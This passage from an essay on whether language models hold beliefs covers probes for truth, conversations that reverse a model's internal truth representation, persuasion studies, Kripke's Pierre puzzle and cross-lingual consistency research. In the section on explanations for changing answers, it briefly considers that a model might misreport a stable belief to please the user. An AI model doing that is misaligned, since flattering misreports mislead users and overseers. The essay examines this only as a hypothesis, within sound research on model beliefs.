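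Uniformity means that the same kind of state marks truth on different subjects, such as the locations of cities and the sizes of numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein cite evidence that models fall short of this, because the pattern that marks truth can differ even between positive and negative statements about cities. They admit that they include uniformity partly for practical reasons. A model could track truth differently for each subject, but researchers would then struggle to read its beliefs on a new one.

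The use criterion requires the model to rely on the internal state when it produces its output. Suppose a user is going out in the rain and can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. The model recommends the umbrella. Researchers then alter the state so that it represents "Umbrellas help keep people dry" as false. If the model now recommends the newspaper, that is evidence that it was using the state as a belief.

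No single criterion is enough to identify a belief, because a state can track some other property that often coincides with truth. For example, a state that marked what most Westerners believe would be fairly accurate and coherent. Goldstein and Levinstein still think that representationalists are better placed than interpretationists to settle the matter, since researchers can inspect every number inside a model. But a state that guides the answer to one wording of a question but not another may not be stable enough to be a belief.

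### Is version 1 70 per cent sure?

Researchers often describe a model as more or less confident, which suggests that it has credences, or degrees of belief. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) make three claims about such descriptions.

They claim, first, that researchers mean it literally when they attribute states such as confidence to models. Some researchers say they want models to report their own confidence honestly, not merely imitate a person with sensible levels of confidence. This contrast would make no sense if "confidence" just meant the probability of a token.

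Keeling and Street next claim that models plausibly have credences but that the evidence is inconclusive. Programs can use a model's internal activity to predict, better than chance, whether a sentence is true. They point out that this would also be possible if the model had desires that happened to be stronger for true propositions. And even if the internal states are like beliefs, they may not come in degrees.

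Finally, they doubt that current methods would measure credences correctly even if models had them. The simplest method is to ask the model how confident it is. But the program samples the reply, so "75 per cent" is one of several figures the model could have given.

Another method is to repeat a question and count the answers, which would give version 1 a credence of 0.7 in Mont Blanc. The count depends on the temperature and on whether the program excludes improbable tokens before it samples. Keeling and Street think researchers can avoid these distortions by leaving the model's trained probabilities as they are, but they know of no explanation for why an answer's frequency should match the model's confidence in it. A person who is 70 per cent sure that Mont Blanc is the highest will name it every time someone asks, not seven times out of ten.

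A third method uses the probability of the token "Yes". Suppose that, after the question in B, version 1 gives the following probabilities:

- 0.50 to "Yes"
- 0.10 to "Sure" and other words of agreement
- 0.20 to "No" and its equivalents
- 0.12 to "Probably"
- 0.08 to irrelevant tokens.

If the credence is the probability of "Yes", it is 0.50. This arbitrarily favours one word of agreement over the others. Adding the others gives 0.60, but then the irrelevant tokens lower the credence for no good reason. We could leave them out by dividing by the total for agreement and disagreement:

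credence = P(agree) / (P(agree) + P(disagree)) = 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75.

This ignores "Probably", which also expresses an attitude to the proposition. There is no obvious way to combine a 12 per cent chance of "Probably" with a 50 per cent chance of "Yes". Keeling and Street add that the probabilities can change if the user starts the question with "Is it true that". So we cannot infer that version 1 is 70 per cent sure from a probability of 0.7 or from seven answers out of ten.

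### How researchers build a probe for truth

A probe is a small, separate program that predicts something from a model's internal activity, without access to the text. Goldstein and Levinstein describe an experiment in which researchers trained a language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. Probes predicted from the model's internal activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of only 1.7 per cent.

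Truth is harder to probe for than the colour of a square. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, built their probe in four steps:

1. They wrote yes/no questions and balanced them so that "Yes" was correct as often as "No". Otherwise the probe could have done well just by favouring one word.
2. They gave the model each question twice, once with "Yes" already filled in as its answer and once with "No".
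3. They recorded the model's activations, the numbers that its network computes, as it processed the answer. This showed how the model represented right and wrong answers alike, including answers it would not have given.
4. They trained a linear classifier on 90 per cent of the questions to separate the activations for right answers from those for wrong ones, and tested it on the rest.

A linear classifier multiplies each activation x by a learned weight w and adds up the results:

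φ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b.

The constant b sets the dividing line, so a positive φ means "right" and a negative φ means "wrong". The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, and φ measures how far along that direction an answer lies. The margin is φ for the right answer minus φ for the wrong one. Suppose someone asks whether Elbrus is higher than Mont Blanc, and φ is 3 for "Yes" and −2 for "No". The margin is 5. If, later in the conversation, φ is −1 for "Yes" and 2 for "No", the margin is −3, and the probe now classifies the wrong answer as the right one.

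### Conversations that reverse the margin

Lampinen and colleagues worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. In their first test, the user announces that it is "opposite day" and asks for the opposite of every real answer, and the model then answers, for instance, that the earth is larger than the sun. After this exchange, Gemma's accuracy on general factual questions fell from 99 per cent to about 12 per cent, as expected, but the probe's margin also became negative. Perhaps the probe had been detecting which answer suited the conversation, which is normally the true one.

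The researchers therefore trained a new probe on both ordinary and opposite-day questions. The probe had to find a direction that marked true answers as true even when the game required false ones.

They then replayed two existing conversations to Gemma as if it had produced the model's side itself. One is about whether the model is conscious. In the other, the model first describes the spiritual power of chakras, supposed energy centres in the body, and ends up describing itself as a god. After both conversations, the margin for general facts, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, stayed roughly the same, and Gemma still answered 95 per cent of these questions correctly. But the margin became negative for questions about the topic of the conversation. Accuracy on these questions fell from 86 to 36 per cent after the conversation about consciousness, and from 78 per cent to zero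 after the one about chakras.

The chakra result is the clearer of the two, because the other depends on the researchers counting the model's denial of conscious experience as correct, which some philosophers would dispute. Answers about general facts were not fully stable either. After the chakra conversation, Gemma's accuracy on basic questions about itself, such as whether it is a large language model, fell from 90 to 63 per cent.

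The reversals also happened when Gemma itself took part in a conversation about consciousness, so the replaying didn't cause them. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the margin went back and forth as each took its turn. Stories had much less effect. A science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun hardly changed the margin, and one about a language model that becomes conscious changed it only somewhat. The margin partly recovered when the researchers added a final exchange to the chakra conversation, in which the user says that the model is under evaluation and the model criticises its earlier answers.

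Lampinen and colleagues think the model's representations adapt to the role it is playing, and that its underlying knowledge or "beliefs" need not have changed. They tested only a few conversations. They also recorded the activations after filling in the answer, so they could not show that these activations cause the model's answers, which Herrmann and Levinstein's use criterion requires. The results count more directly against uniformity, because a direction that marks truth across many subjects at the start of a conversation may stop doing so for one of them by the end.

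### Changing a model's opinions

Many conversations put pressure on a model without asking it to play a role. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between opposing statements, gave them something to discuss or read, and then asked again. The discussions covered moral dilemmas and requests that one model had accepted and another had refused.

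GPT-5 changed its choice in 54.7 per cent of cases after a debate with another model, and in 72.7 per cent when the other model spent ten rounds trying to persuade it with information. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its choice in 24.9 and 27.2 per cent of cases, respectively. If GPT-5 had picked its second answers at random, about half would have changed, so the persuasion mostly moved its opinions to the other side rather than just unsettling them.

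Reading had smaller effects. The researchers gave models political texts of up to 80,000 words and asked them 51 questions on subjects such as gun control. Grok 4 changed 27.2 per cent of its stated opinions and GPT-5 changed 13.5 per cent. When GPT-5 searched the web for its own material, it changed only 1.7 per cent, which suggests that chance alone seldom changes its answers to these questions.

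Geng and colleagues also examined the models' actions. A model that supports veganism, for example, should choose a vegan restaurant when it books a table. After a debate, the position implied by the model's actions changed in about 40 per cent of cases for both GPT-5 and Claude. Claude's actions changed more often than its stated opinions, and GPT-5's changed less often. Another language model judged which position an action implied, so some of the mismatch may come from its mistakes.

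A change of opinion does not show that there was no belief. Goldstein and Levinstein discuss the philosopher Grace Helton's argument that a person believes something only if she can give it up in the face of strong evidence. If Helton is right, a model whose answers never changed would be a poor candidate for belief. The reason a model's answers change matters more than whether they change. In moral dilemmas, GPT-5 changed its choice in 65.7 per cent of cases when another model appealed to empathy and in 64.4 per cent when it cited the views of elites. Information did not change its choice much more often. It is hard to say what counts as evidence in a moral dilemma, but the kind of argument made fairly little difference to how often GPT-5 gave way. The models' stated opinions mostly changed in the early rounds, whereas their actions changed more as the persuasion went on. All the models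 dated from 2025, and none of the questions concerned plain facts such as the heights of mountains.

### Four explanations of the changes

The simplest explanation is that a model whose answers shift in this way has no belief on the subject. If so, attributing a belief to it should not help us predict its answers to new prompts, and we should find no internal state that functions as a belief. The chakra conversation fits this fairly well, because both the answers and the margin reversed even though the model had received no good evidence. But the explanation covers only some subjects, since Gemma kept its grasp of basic science through the same conversation. Similarly, version 1 might believe that Mont Blanc is in the Alps and have no belief about whether it is the highest mountain in Europe.

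Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that a model could instead have one stable belief and sometimes misreport it, perhaps because its real goal is to please the user. In that case, some internal state should stay the same while the answers change. Opposite day, when the model gives false answers on request, comes close to this, and the researchers built their second probe on the assumption that the model's activations still distinguish true from false. But in the chakra conversation, that probe's margin reversed along with the answers. The stable belief may lie somewhere the probe did not measure, and the partial recovery after the model's self-criticism offers some support for this. But unless its proponents can specify where, no experiment could count against the idea. Geng and colleagues' results for Claude don't fit simple flattery either, since a flatterer's words should change more readily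 than their actions.

A related but more plausible defence uses Goldstein and Levinstein's distinction between the lasting representations in a model's weights and the temporary ones in its activations. The chakra conversation didn't change Gemma's weights, so Gemma might have kept a lasting belief while temporarily judging the opposite, as a person can be briefly persuaded by an argument and return to her earlier view the next morning.

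Beliefs might also belong to conversations or personas, so that version 1 as a whole has no single view to report or misreport. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that a chatbot that writes poetry in one session and plays chess in another could be two agents, and that only the second wants to win at chess. If so, words, actions and internal states should largely agree within each session. The scripted argument about consciousness is a problem for the view that each conversation has its own beliefs, because those beliefs would have changed with every message. Personas fit better, with one for each side of the argument, although Lampinen and colleagues would call these roles, not believers.

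For version 1, this explanation would imply ten separate believers, seven who think the highest mountain is Mont Blanc and three who think it is Elbrus, possibly because of one randomly chosen token. A single answer is weak evidence of a belief. We could continue each conversation and ask which mountain a climber should choose to reach the highest point in Europe. If the later answers matched the earlier ones, the case for ten believers would be stronger, but the match might only show that the model tends to stay consistent with earlier text in the conversation.

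The remaining possibility is that one believer has fragmented beliefs. In 1982 the philosopher David Lewis wrote that he once thought that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These beliefs could not all be true, but he relied on different ones in different situations and did not put them together. Robert Stalnaker likewise held that a person can have several separate belief states, each of which guides her in only some situations.

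If a model's beliefs are fragmented in this way, cues in the prompt should determine which fragment it uses, and each fragment should be fairly coherent. The chakra conversation could be such a cue, since it affected questions about chakras far more than questions about physics. But fragmentation cannot explain why version 1 gives different answers to an identical prompt in ten new conversations, because the cues are the same each time. Models also differ from Lewis, who could permanently correct his beliefs once he noticed the conflict. If a user shows version 1 both of its answers, it may withdraw one of them, but its weights stay the same, so the inconsistency remains.

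Different cases may have different explanations. A role seems to explain Gemma's reversals best, because they changed with the speaker in the scripted argument and were weak after stories. Version 1 split its ten answers seven to three, so the most cautious conclusion is that it has no settled belief about which mountain is the highest, unless further questions reveal a pattern that those answers don't show.

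### Can "believes" be true for one purpose and false for another?

Some philosophers think that the truth of a belief report depends on the conversation it occurs in. Mark Crimmins and John Perry compare belief reports with "It is raining", which is about a particular place without mentioning it. In their view, a belief report is also about something it doesn't mention, a particular way of thinking of a thing. "The Babylonians believed that Venus was visible in the evening" can be true in a conversation about the body they saw in the evening sky, and false in one about the body they saw in the morning.

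Other versions of this idea concern when a person can use what she knows. In an example from Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo, someone can easily spell "dreamt" but cannot think of an English word that ends in "mt". If we want to know whether she will spell "dreamt" correctly, we can say she believes that it ends in "mt". But saying so would be misleading, and perhaps false, if we are wondering why she can't finish her crossword. On this approach, a belief report is about the information that guides someone in the situations under discussion.

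This helps somewhat with A. Suppose a user wants to know what version 1 is likely to answer if he asks in plain English for the highest mountain in Europe. For his purpose, "Version 1 believes that it is Mont Blanc" may count as true, since he will get that answer seven times out of ten. A teacher who needs the same answer in every pupil's conversation can deny that sentence without contradicting him, because they have different standards for how stable a belief must be.

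But whatever the user's purpose, version 1 doesn't have a belief if nothing about it meets even his looser standard. And if representationalists are right, seven matching answers are not enough for either of them, because they don't show what produced the answers.

E shows more clearly why usefulness is not enough. Thinking "He believes that Mont Blanc has no equal" helps a user who is playing along with the Alpine guide predict that he will look down on Elbrus. The guide believes this in the way that Hamlet believes his uncle is a murderer. It doesn't follow that version 1 believes it, just as an actor doesn't acquire Hamlet's suspicions because they help the audience follow the play.

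A context-sensitive theory therefore still needs a way to tell belief from pretence. The user could drop the game and ask plainly whether any mountain in Europe is higher than Mont Blanc. If version 1 then names Elbrus, the guide's praise was probably only a performance. Lampinen and colleagues' experiments with stories suggest that an openly fictional frame leaves a model's representation of the facts mostly intact, though the experiments did not test a role like the guide's. A conversation that drifted into the guide's voice over many messages, with no instruction to pretend, might be more like the conversation about chakras. Version 1 might then keep praising Mont Blanc after a plain question, and readers might not be able to tell from the transcript where the performance began.

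## Does a model believe the same thing in every language?

If "Europe" covers the same territory in A and C, version 1 affirmed a claim in English and denied it in Italian. A reporter could conclude that it has contradictory beliefs, a different belief in each language, or no belief on the subject. In 1979 Kripke raised a similar problem about a person.

Pierre grows up in France speaking only French. He hears about a famous city called "Londres", and because of what he hears, he says "Londres est jolie" ("London is pretty"). Later he moves to an unattractive part of London and learns English by talking to his neighbours, without translating it into French. They call the city "London", and Pierre comes to assent to "London is not pretty". He does not realise that London is Londres, so he sees no reason to withdraw what he said in French.

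Does Pierre believe that London is pretty? Kripke's argument relies on two principles, which Sider, in *Kripke’s Puzzle about Belief*, states roughly as follows:

- **Disquotation:** if a normal speaker of a language sincerely and reflectively assents to a sentence, she believes what it says.
- **Translation:** if a sentence is true in one language, any translation of it is true in the other language.

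We can now reason about Pierre:

1. Pierre sincerely and reflectively assents to "Londres est jolie".
2. By disquotation in French, "Pierre croit que Londres est jolie" is true.
3. By translation, Pierre believes that London is pretty.
4. Pierre sincerely and reflectively assents to "London is not pretty".
5. By disquotation in English, Pierre believes that London is not pretty.

Lines 3 and 5 give Pierre contradictory beliefs. Kripke held that anyone with contradictory beliefs can in principle notice and correct them. Pierre can't, however good he is at logic, because he doesn't know that the two names refer to the same city.

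A stronger principle states that a speaker who is not holding anything back is disposed to assent to a sentence if *and only if* she believes what it says. Pierre is not disposed to assent to "London is pretty", so by this principle he does not believe that London is pretty. This contradicts line 3, so our own description of Pierre is now contradictory, which is worse than Pierre contradicting himself.

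Kripke used the puzzle to answer an objection to John Stuart Mill's view that a name contributes only its bearer to the meaning of a sentence. Lois Lane assents to "Superman can fly" but not to "Clark can fly", although both names refer to the same man. Mill's critics infer that she believes one thing and not the other, so the names must differ in meaning. But they rely on disquotation to infer what Lois believes from what she assents to, and Pierre's case shows that disquotation can lead to absurd results even without assuming Mill's view.

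The puzzle can arise without translation. *Disquotation and Proper Names* (Jacobson-Horowitz, 2005) retells Kripke's story of Peter, who hears about a pianist called Paderewski and assents to "Paderewski had musical talent". He then hears about a Polish politician called Paderewski, assumes this is someone else, and assents to "Paderewski had no musical talent". The pianist and the politician were the same man, so disquotation in English alone leads us to attribute contradictory beliefs to Peter.

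### What does Pierre believe?

Kripke did not officially endorse any solution. According to Salmon's *A Note on Kripke's Puzzle about Belief*, Kripke leaned towards the view that "Pierre believes that London is pretty" is neither true nor false. On that view, our practice of reporting beliefs works in ordinary cases but does not determine an answer in this one.

Salmon thinks that disquotation is true more or less by definition, provided that we restrict it to ordinary sentences and normal circumstances. On his view, Pierre therefore has both beliefs. Salmon rejects the other half of the stronger principle, the converse of disquotation, which says that a speaker who believes what a sentence says will be disposed to assent to it. Pierre believes that London is pretty but refuses to assent to the English sentence. This removes the contradiction in our description of Pierre, but it means that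 a perfectly logical person can have contradictory beliefs. It also makes the belief report less useful, because someone who hears only that Pierre believes London is pretty would expect him to recommend his neighbourhood to visitors.

David Lewis agreed that both reports are true but denied that Pierre believes either the proposition that London is pretty or the proposition that it is not. This odd-sounding view makes some sense given how Pierre takes the world to be. He thinks there is a pretty city that he heard about in France and a different, ugly city where he lives. The world could have been like that, so his beliefs are consistent. On this view, each report is true because of what Pierre thinks about one of these supposed cities. McGlone, in *Lewis on What Puzzling Pierre Does Not Believe*, finds it hard to separate believing that London is pretty from believing the proposition that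 London is pretty. He thinks Lewis answered one version of this objection but that a slightly different version remains a serious problem.

Others blame disquotation. The philosopher Robert Brandom compares names to pronouns. A person who hears "it" twice may not know whether both uses refer to the same thing, and the same can happen with "Paderewski". Jacobson-Horowitz replies that this explains why Peter is ignorant but not why his ignorance should make disquotation fail. She prefers an idea from Brian Loar, who imagines that Pierre also comes to find London pretty when he lives there. Loar thinks Pierre then has two beliefs, as different from each other as the belief that Paris is pretty and the belief that Rio is. "Pierre believes that London is pretty" reports both, because it specifies only which city they are about. Jacobson-Horowitz concludes that disquotation never fully captures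 a belief that involves a name.

### The same derivation for A and C

The argument about version 1 has the same form, with the languages reversed:

1. Version 1 outputs "Mont Blanc is the highest mountain in Europe" in answer to a question.
2. By disquotation in English, version 1 believes that Mont Blanc is the highest mountain in Europe.
3. Version 1 outputs an Italian sentence that denies this of Monte Bianco.
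4. By disquotation in Italian, an Italian speaker can truly report, in Italian, that version 1 believes that Monte Bianco is not the highest mountain in Europe.
5. By translation, version 1 believes that Mont Blanc is not the highest mountain in Europe.

Kripke excluded sentences with troublesome ambiguities. Salmon points out that even "London is pretty" is ambiguous, because there is also a London in Ontario. He allows such sentences as long as the report uses the name in the speaker's sense. Lines 2 and 5 therefore conflict only if "Europe" has the same borders in both. Even if it does, the argument has several weak points that it does not have for Pierre.

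Disquotation requires sincere assent, and to assent sincerely is, roughly, to express what one believes. We can therefore use disquotation to work out *which* beliefs a believer has, but not to show that something is a believer. Nobody doubts that Pierre has beliefs about cities, but whether version 1 has any is part of what we want to find out.

It is also unclear what would count as reflection. A chatbot may answer without any intermediate reasoning, and if we ask it to reason first, the result depends on the language of the reasoning. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (Diskind, Trainin and colleagues, 2026) describes an Italian question about where the Argentine lawyer Rubén Saúl Stiglitz took his law degree. The model answered the University of Buenos Aires when it first translated the question into English. When it could choose the language, it chose Spanish and correctly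 answered the National University of La Plata. In a larger test with factual questions in 13 languages, answers in two languages agreed 49.8 per cent of the time without reasoning. Reasoning in the language of the question raised this only to 58.5 per cent.

The argument also assumes a single believer, as in Pierre's case. If beliefs belong to threads or virtual instances, A and C have two different believers, and their disagreement is no more puzzling than one between an Englishwoman and an Italian.

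Finally, Pierre puzzles us because he is rational. He would correct his beliefs if he could see the conflict, so it seems unfair to accuse him of inconsistency. We have much less reason to assume that version 1 would correct its beliefs, since it has no occasion to compare its English and Italian answers. If it does have contradictory beliefs, we can call this a defect. Version 1 also seems to lack Pierre's excuse, because a chatbot that speaks good Italian will readily translate "Monte Bianco" as "Mont Blanc", whereas Pierre would deny that Londres is London.

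### Does a model know that Monte Bianco is Mont Blanc?

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models give different answers in different languages because they fail to connect the names each language uses for the same thing. In *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency*, they studied 12 models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, using 17 languages (136 pairs) and 2,619 facts, such as that the capital of France is Paris. For each fact and language pair, they asked the model for the fact in both languages and had it translate the two names involved, here France and Paris, in both directions.

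They measured cross-lingual consistency by dividing the number of facts a model got right in both languages by the number it got right in at least one. If a model gets 50 facts right in both English and Italian, 20 only in English and 5 only in Italian, its consistency is 50/75, or about 0.67. Facts that it gets wrong in both languages do not count, even if it gives the same wrong answer twice.

Models answered more consistently in language pairs where they translated names well. For every model, the correlation between consistency and success at translating the subject of the fact, such as France, was above 0.7. When all four translations tested for a fact failed, the model gave the right answer in both languages less than 10 per cent of the time. These failures resemble Pierre's, since the model seems not to connect the two names.

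But such failures were rare in the better models. Gemma 3 12B aligned more than 99 per cent of facts but got only 64 per cent right in both languages, so nearly all its failures concerned facts for which it could translate at least one name. Some of these failures reflected ignorance in both languages, and translating one name out of two is an easy test. Even so, a model can apparently know that two names refer to the same thing and still fail to use in one language what it can state in another. Pierre, by contrast, would see the conflict at once if someone told him that Londres is London.

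Liu and colleagues also tried giving the models the English names. In a Japanese question about France, for example, they added "France" in brackets after the Japanese name. This raised consistency from 0.78 to 0.83 for Gemma 3 12B and from 0.39 to 0.55 for OLMo 2 13B, which was trained mainly on English text. The improvement lasts only while the English name is in the prompt, whereas Pierre would need to be told only once.

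Another test changes only the name. *Are Knowledge and Reference in Multilingual Language Models Cross-Lingually Consistent?* (Ai, Ihsani and Kan, 2025) has models complete English sentences such as "Paris is the capital of", with "Paris" replaced by its name in one of 52 other languages. They reasoned, following Frege, that a consistent model should give the same completions for names with the same reference. The completions changed more when the other language was unlike English, and in two of the three types of model tested, a difference in script had the largest effect. Larger models were only slightly more consistent. These were older and mostly small models, and a Tamil name in an English sentence is unusual enough to affect the completion by itself. But the design suits our example well, because we could put "Monte Bianco" into the English question from A and see whether version 1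 still names the same mountain.

### Comparing whole sets of answers

One answer in each language is weak evidence, because answers vary by chance. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (Manev, 2026) therefore compares distributions of answers. Manev asked four models, including Gemma 3 12B and Llama 4 Maverick, for facts in English, German, Spanish, Swedish, Bulgarian and Korean. He collected ten answers to each question at each of two temperatures, then used a program to translate them into English so that he could count them.

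He measured the difference between two languages with the Jensen–Shannon distance. If P and Q are the two distributions and M is their average, the distance is

√(½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)),

where KL(P‖M) = Σ P(x) log₂(P(x)/M(x)) measures how far P departs from M. The distance is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no answer in common. Suppose version 1 splits 70 to 30 between Mont Blanc and Elbrus in English and 40 to 60 in Italian. The distance is then about 0.26.

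The average distance in Manev's study ranged from 0.13 between Spanish and Swedish to 0.28 between Bulgarian and Korean. It was also 0.13 for questions about capitals, but about 0.40 for questions about people's occupations and cities of origin. The small distances could be due to chance, because two sets of ten answers drawn from the same 70–30 split would be about 0.15 apart on average. The large distances do not always indicate a mistake or a contradiction, because a person can have two nationalities or several occupations, and a model may mention one in English and another in Bulgarian.

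Manev then asked Gemma questions in English but told it to answer as someone from a German, Spanish or Bulgarian background. In eight of nine comparisons, this moved its English answers closer to those it gave in the corresponding language. He concludes that the inconsistency is at least partly "a selection problem". Gemma could produce the other answers in English, but an ordinary English question did not elicit them. This looks more like the fragmented beliefs Lewis described, with the language of the question as the cue, than like Pierre's ignorance. However, telling a model to adopt a perspective may also produce a performance, as in E.

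### Why more accurate models look more consistent

Two correct answers to a question with only one right answer have to agree, but wrong answers can differ in many ways. A model that learns more facts will therefore usually become more consistent, even if nothing has changed in how it connects its languages. Suppose we ask 100 questions in English and Italian, before and after some improvement to a model:

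| | Questions before | Questions after | Share whose answers agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right in both languages | 40 | 60 | 100% |
| Right in one language | 30 | 25 | 0% |
| Wrong in both languages | 30 | 15 | 20% |

Before the improvement, the answers agree on 40 + 0 + 6 = 46 questions, and afterwards on 60 + 0 + 3 = 63. Consistency rises by 17 points, but the share of answers that agree *within each row* does not change, so the whole increase comes from accuracy.

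Diskind and colleagues use this idea to separate the two effects. They calculate how consistent a new method should be if it differs from the old one only in accuracy:

expected consistency = Σ P_old(agree | s) × P_new(s).

Here s stands for the three rows of the table. Anything above the expected figure is a gain in consistency itself.

They applied the test to methods that have a model consult several languages before it answers. In the most thorough method, the model answered separately in each of a fixed set of languages and took the most common result. Agreement between answers in different languages rose from 49.8 to 74.1 per cent. The improvement in accuracy alone would have raised it to 68.1 per cent, so only 6 of the 24 points were a gain in consistency itself. That gain was 4.3 points when the model chose a single language to reason in, and 1.7 points when it reasoned in the language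 of the question.

Even the 6 points do not show that the model now holds one view in all its languages. The method draws on the same languages whichever language the user writes in, so its answers would tend to match even if the model's "opinion" differed from one language to another.

Shared mistakes may reveal more about a model's beliefs than shared correct answers do. A model could learn that Canberra is the capital of Australia separately from English and Italian texts. If it makes the same unusual mistake in both languages, a common source inside the model is more likely, though a misconception popular in both languages could also explain it. Liu and colleagues used a measure that excludes shared mistakes, while the measure in Diskind and colleagues counts them.

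### Training a model to agree with itself

Developers can also train for consistency directly. In *PolyFact*, von Rad, Arts and colleagues (2026) turned 58,807 facts into multiple-choice questions in 12 languages, including English, Chinese, Bengali and Swahili. They used the questions to compare four training methods on OLMo 2, which had learned mostly from English text, and Qwen 2.5, which had learned from many languages. Each model has about seven billion parameters. Before this training, OLMo 2 answered only 1.7 per cent of the test questions correctly in every one of the 12 languages, and Qwen 2.5 answered 5.3 per cent.

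The first method, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), trains the model on the correct answer in each language separately. DCO trains it to give corresponding answers similar probabilities in different languages. CM-Align uses the model's English answers as the standard for its answers in other languages. The last method is a version of GRPO, which has the model try each question several times and reinforces the better attempts. In this version, each attempt answers the question in all 12 languages and earns a point for each correct answer, plus a bonus if all 12 are correct.

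The table gives the changes in percentage points. The last two columns come from a separate test in which the models had to write the answer instead of choosing an option.

| Method | Right in all 12 languages, OLMo 2 | Right in all 12 languages, Qwen 2.5 | Accuracy without options, OLMo 2 | Accuracy without options, Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | +0.1 | +3.4 | +1.3 | +2.8 |
| DCO | +4.7 | +6.5 | +6.3 | −0.6 |
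| CM-Align | +2.6 | +1.6 | +11.8 | +5.6 |
| GRPO | +0.2 | +2.4 | +8.4 | +9.4 |

SFT can also raise accuracy without making a model much more consistent. It raised OLMo 2's accuracy on the multiple-choice questions by about 4 points but hardly changed the share it got right in every language. Von Rad and colleagues think the model memorised answers one language at a time. DCO improved consistency the most, but even after DCO, Qwen 2.5 got fewer than one question in eight right in all 12 languages.

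DCO's results for Qwen 2.5 also show why consistent answers may be weak evidence of a shared belief. After DCO, the model chose the right option in every language more often, but it did no better when it had to answer without options. We would expect a belief to guide both kinds of answer. GRPO improved multiple-choice scores less than DCO did and answers without options more, including in ten languages not used in training, where Qwen 2.5 gained 8.2 points. This is closer to what we would expect if the model had learned to use the same information in different languages. But both models are small, and a larger one might respond differently.

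### When the words do not match

All these studies treat different answers as a failure, or at least as something to reduce. This makes sense if the question means the same thing in both languages, but an accepted translation may not preserve its meaning.

Mizumoto, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-linguistic disagreement as a conflict of semantic alignment norms in multilingual AI*, discuss an earlier survey by Mizumoto about knowing how to do something. In one story, a person has never skied but has learned about skiing from textbooks and videos. Only 19 per cent of English speakers said that this person knows how to ski, compared with 68 per cent of Japanese speakers who answered in Japanese. In another story, someone gains the ability to sing well by artificial means, without practice. This time, 79 per cent of English speakers said that the person knows how to sing well, compared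 with 17 per cent of Japanese speakers.

The researchers attribute this to a difference in meaning. English speakers seem to require the ability, while the Japanese expression is closer to knowing how one *should* do something. A cultural difference could also play a part, but if one group were simply more generous or more strict, the groups would not differ in opposite directions in the two stories. The Japanese expression is still the accepted translation. When the researchers had a translation program and a chatbot translate such sentences into the other language and back, they generally got the same kind of sentence.

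If the researchers are right, the principle of translation fails for ordinary translations. The Japanese sentence about the skier can be true while its standard English translation is false. Salmon's version avoids this problem by covering only translations that preserve content exactly, but a reporter can't assume that a translation from a dictionary or a translation program does so.

A model asked about the skier therefore cannot both give the same answer in English and Japanese and agree with most speakers of each language. In 2024, Mizumoto and colleagues put the stories to four chatbots, usually five times in each language. ChatGPT and Claude answered "no" to both stories in both languages, so they disagreed with most Japanese speakers about the skier and with most English speakers about the singer. Microsoft's Copilot agreed with most speakers of each language on both stories, but not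 on a similar one about swimming. These systems are now out of date, and five answers are a small sample, but the conflict between answering consistently and following local usage does not depend on the model.

The researchers also pointed out to the chatbots that their answers differed between languages. Copilot agreed that it had been inconsistent, even though its answers were the easiest to defend. Gemini sometimes defended the difference, but its defence was neither stable nor convincing. A chatbot withdrawing an answer is therefore poor evidence that the answer conflicted with its answer in the other language.

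For the same reason, an English reporter should not write "Copilot said in Japanese that the skier knows how to ski." Naming the language does not help, because readers will still understand "knows how" in the English sense. She could write "Copilot said, in effect, that the skier knows how one is supposed to ski," or she could keep the Japanese verb and explain it.

### Reporting an Italian answer in English

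C is easier to report. "Version 1 said that Mont Blanc is not the highest mountain in Europe" is faithful if the Italian word for Europe covered the same territory in that conversation as "Europe" does for the reporter's readers. Davidson's samesaying can hold between languages, so the report is true even if it doesn't mention Italian. Adding "in Italian" still helps, because readers may otherwise expect the same answer to an English question.

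Before using "believes", a reporter needs to know how much the language changes the model's answers. Suppose she asks the question many times in each language, and version 1 names Mont Blanc about 70 per cent of the time in both. A and C then differ only by chance, and it would be wrong to write "when asked in Italian, version 1 believes that Mont Blanc is not the highest", because most of its Italian answers name Mont Blanc. If version 1 instead nearly always names Mont Blanc in English and nearly always answers in Italian that it is not the highest, a report that it believes either thing needs to specify the language. Even then, "when asked in Italian, version 1 answers that Mont Blanc is not the highest" is safer, because it leaves open whether the model believes what it answers.

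The difference might also come from the name rather than the language. The reporter can check by asking about "Monte Bianco" in an English question and about "Mont Blanc" in an Italian one. If the denial also appears in English when the question uses "Monte Bianco", then "when asked in Italian" is the wrong qualification, and she should write "when asked about the mountain as Monte Bianco". She could then ask version 1 whether Monte Bianco is Mont Blanc. If it answers no, its case is like Pierre's. If it answers yes and still gives different answers about the mountain, they can't be explained by ignorance that the two names refer to the same mountain.

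## Do assertions and beliefs carry over between versions?

Suppose a user gets A from a chatbot in spring and F in autumn, after the company has replaced version 1 with version 2. The user might say that the chatbot has changed its mind about Mont Blanc, or that the new version disagrees with the old one. F contradicts A only if "Europe" in A includes the Caucasus, but people can change their minds without contradicting themselves. A geography teacher who always answered "Mont Blanc", but answers as in F after reading about the disputed border, has replaced an unconditional opinion with a conditional one.

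A change of mind requires that the same subject held an earlier belief and revised it for reasons. If the teacher had never had an opinion about the mountain, she would have formed an opinion rather than changed her mind. If a blow to the head had altered her answer, we would say the injury had changed her. If she had retired and her successor had given the new answer, the two teachers would disagree.

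A new spokeswoman can withdraw her predecessor's statement, but version 2 had no record of A when it produced F, so F does not withdraw A.

### What does a product name cover?

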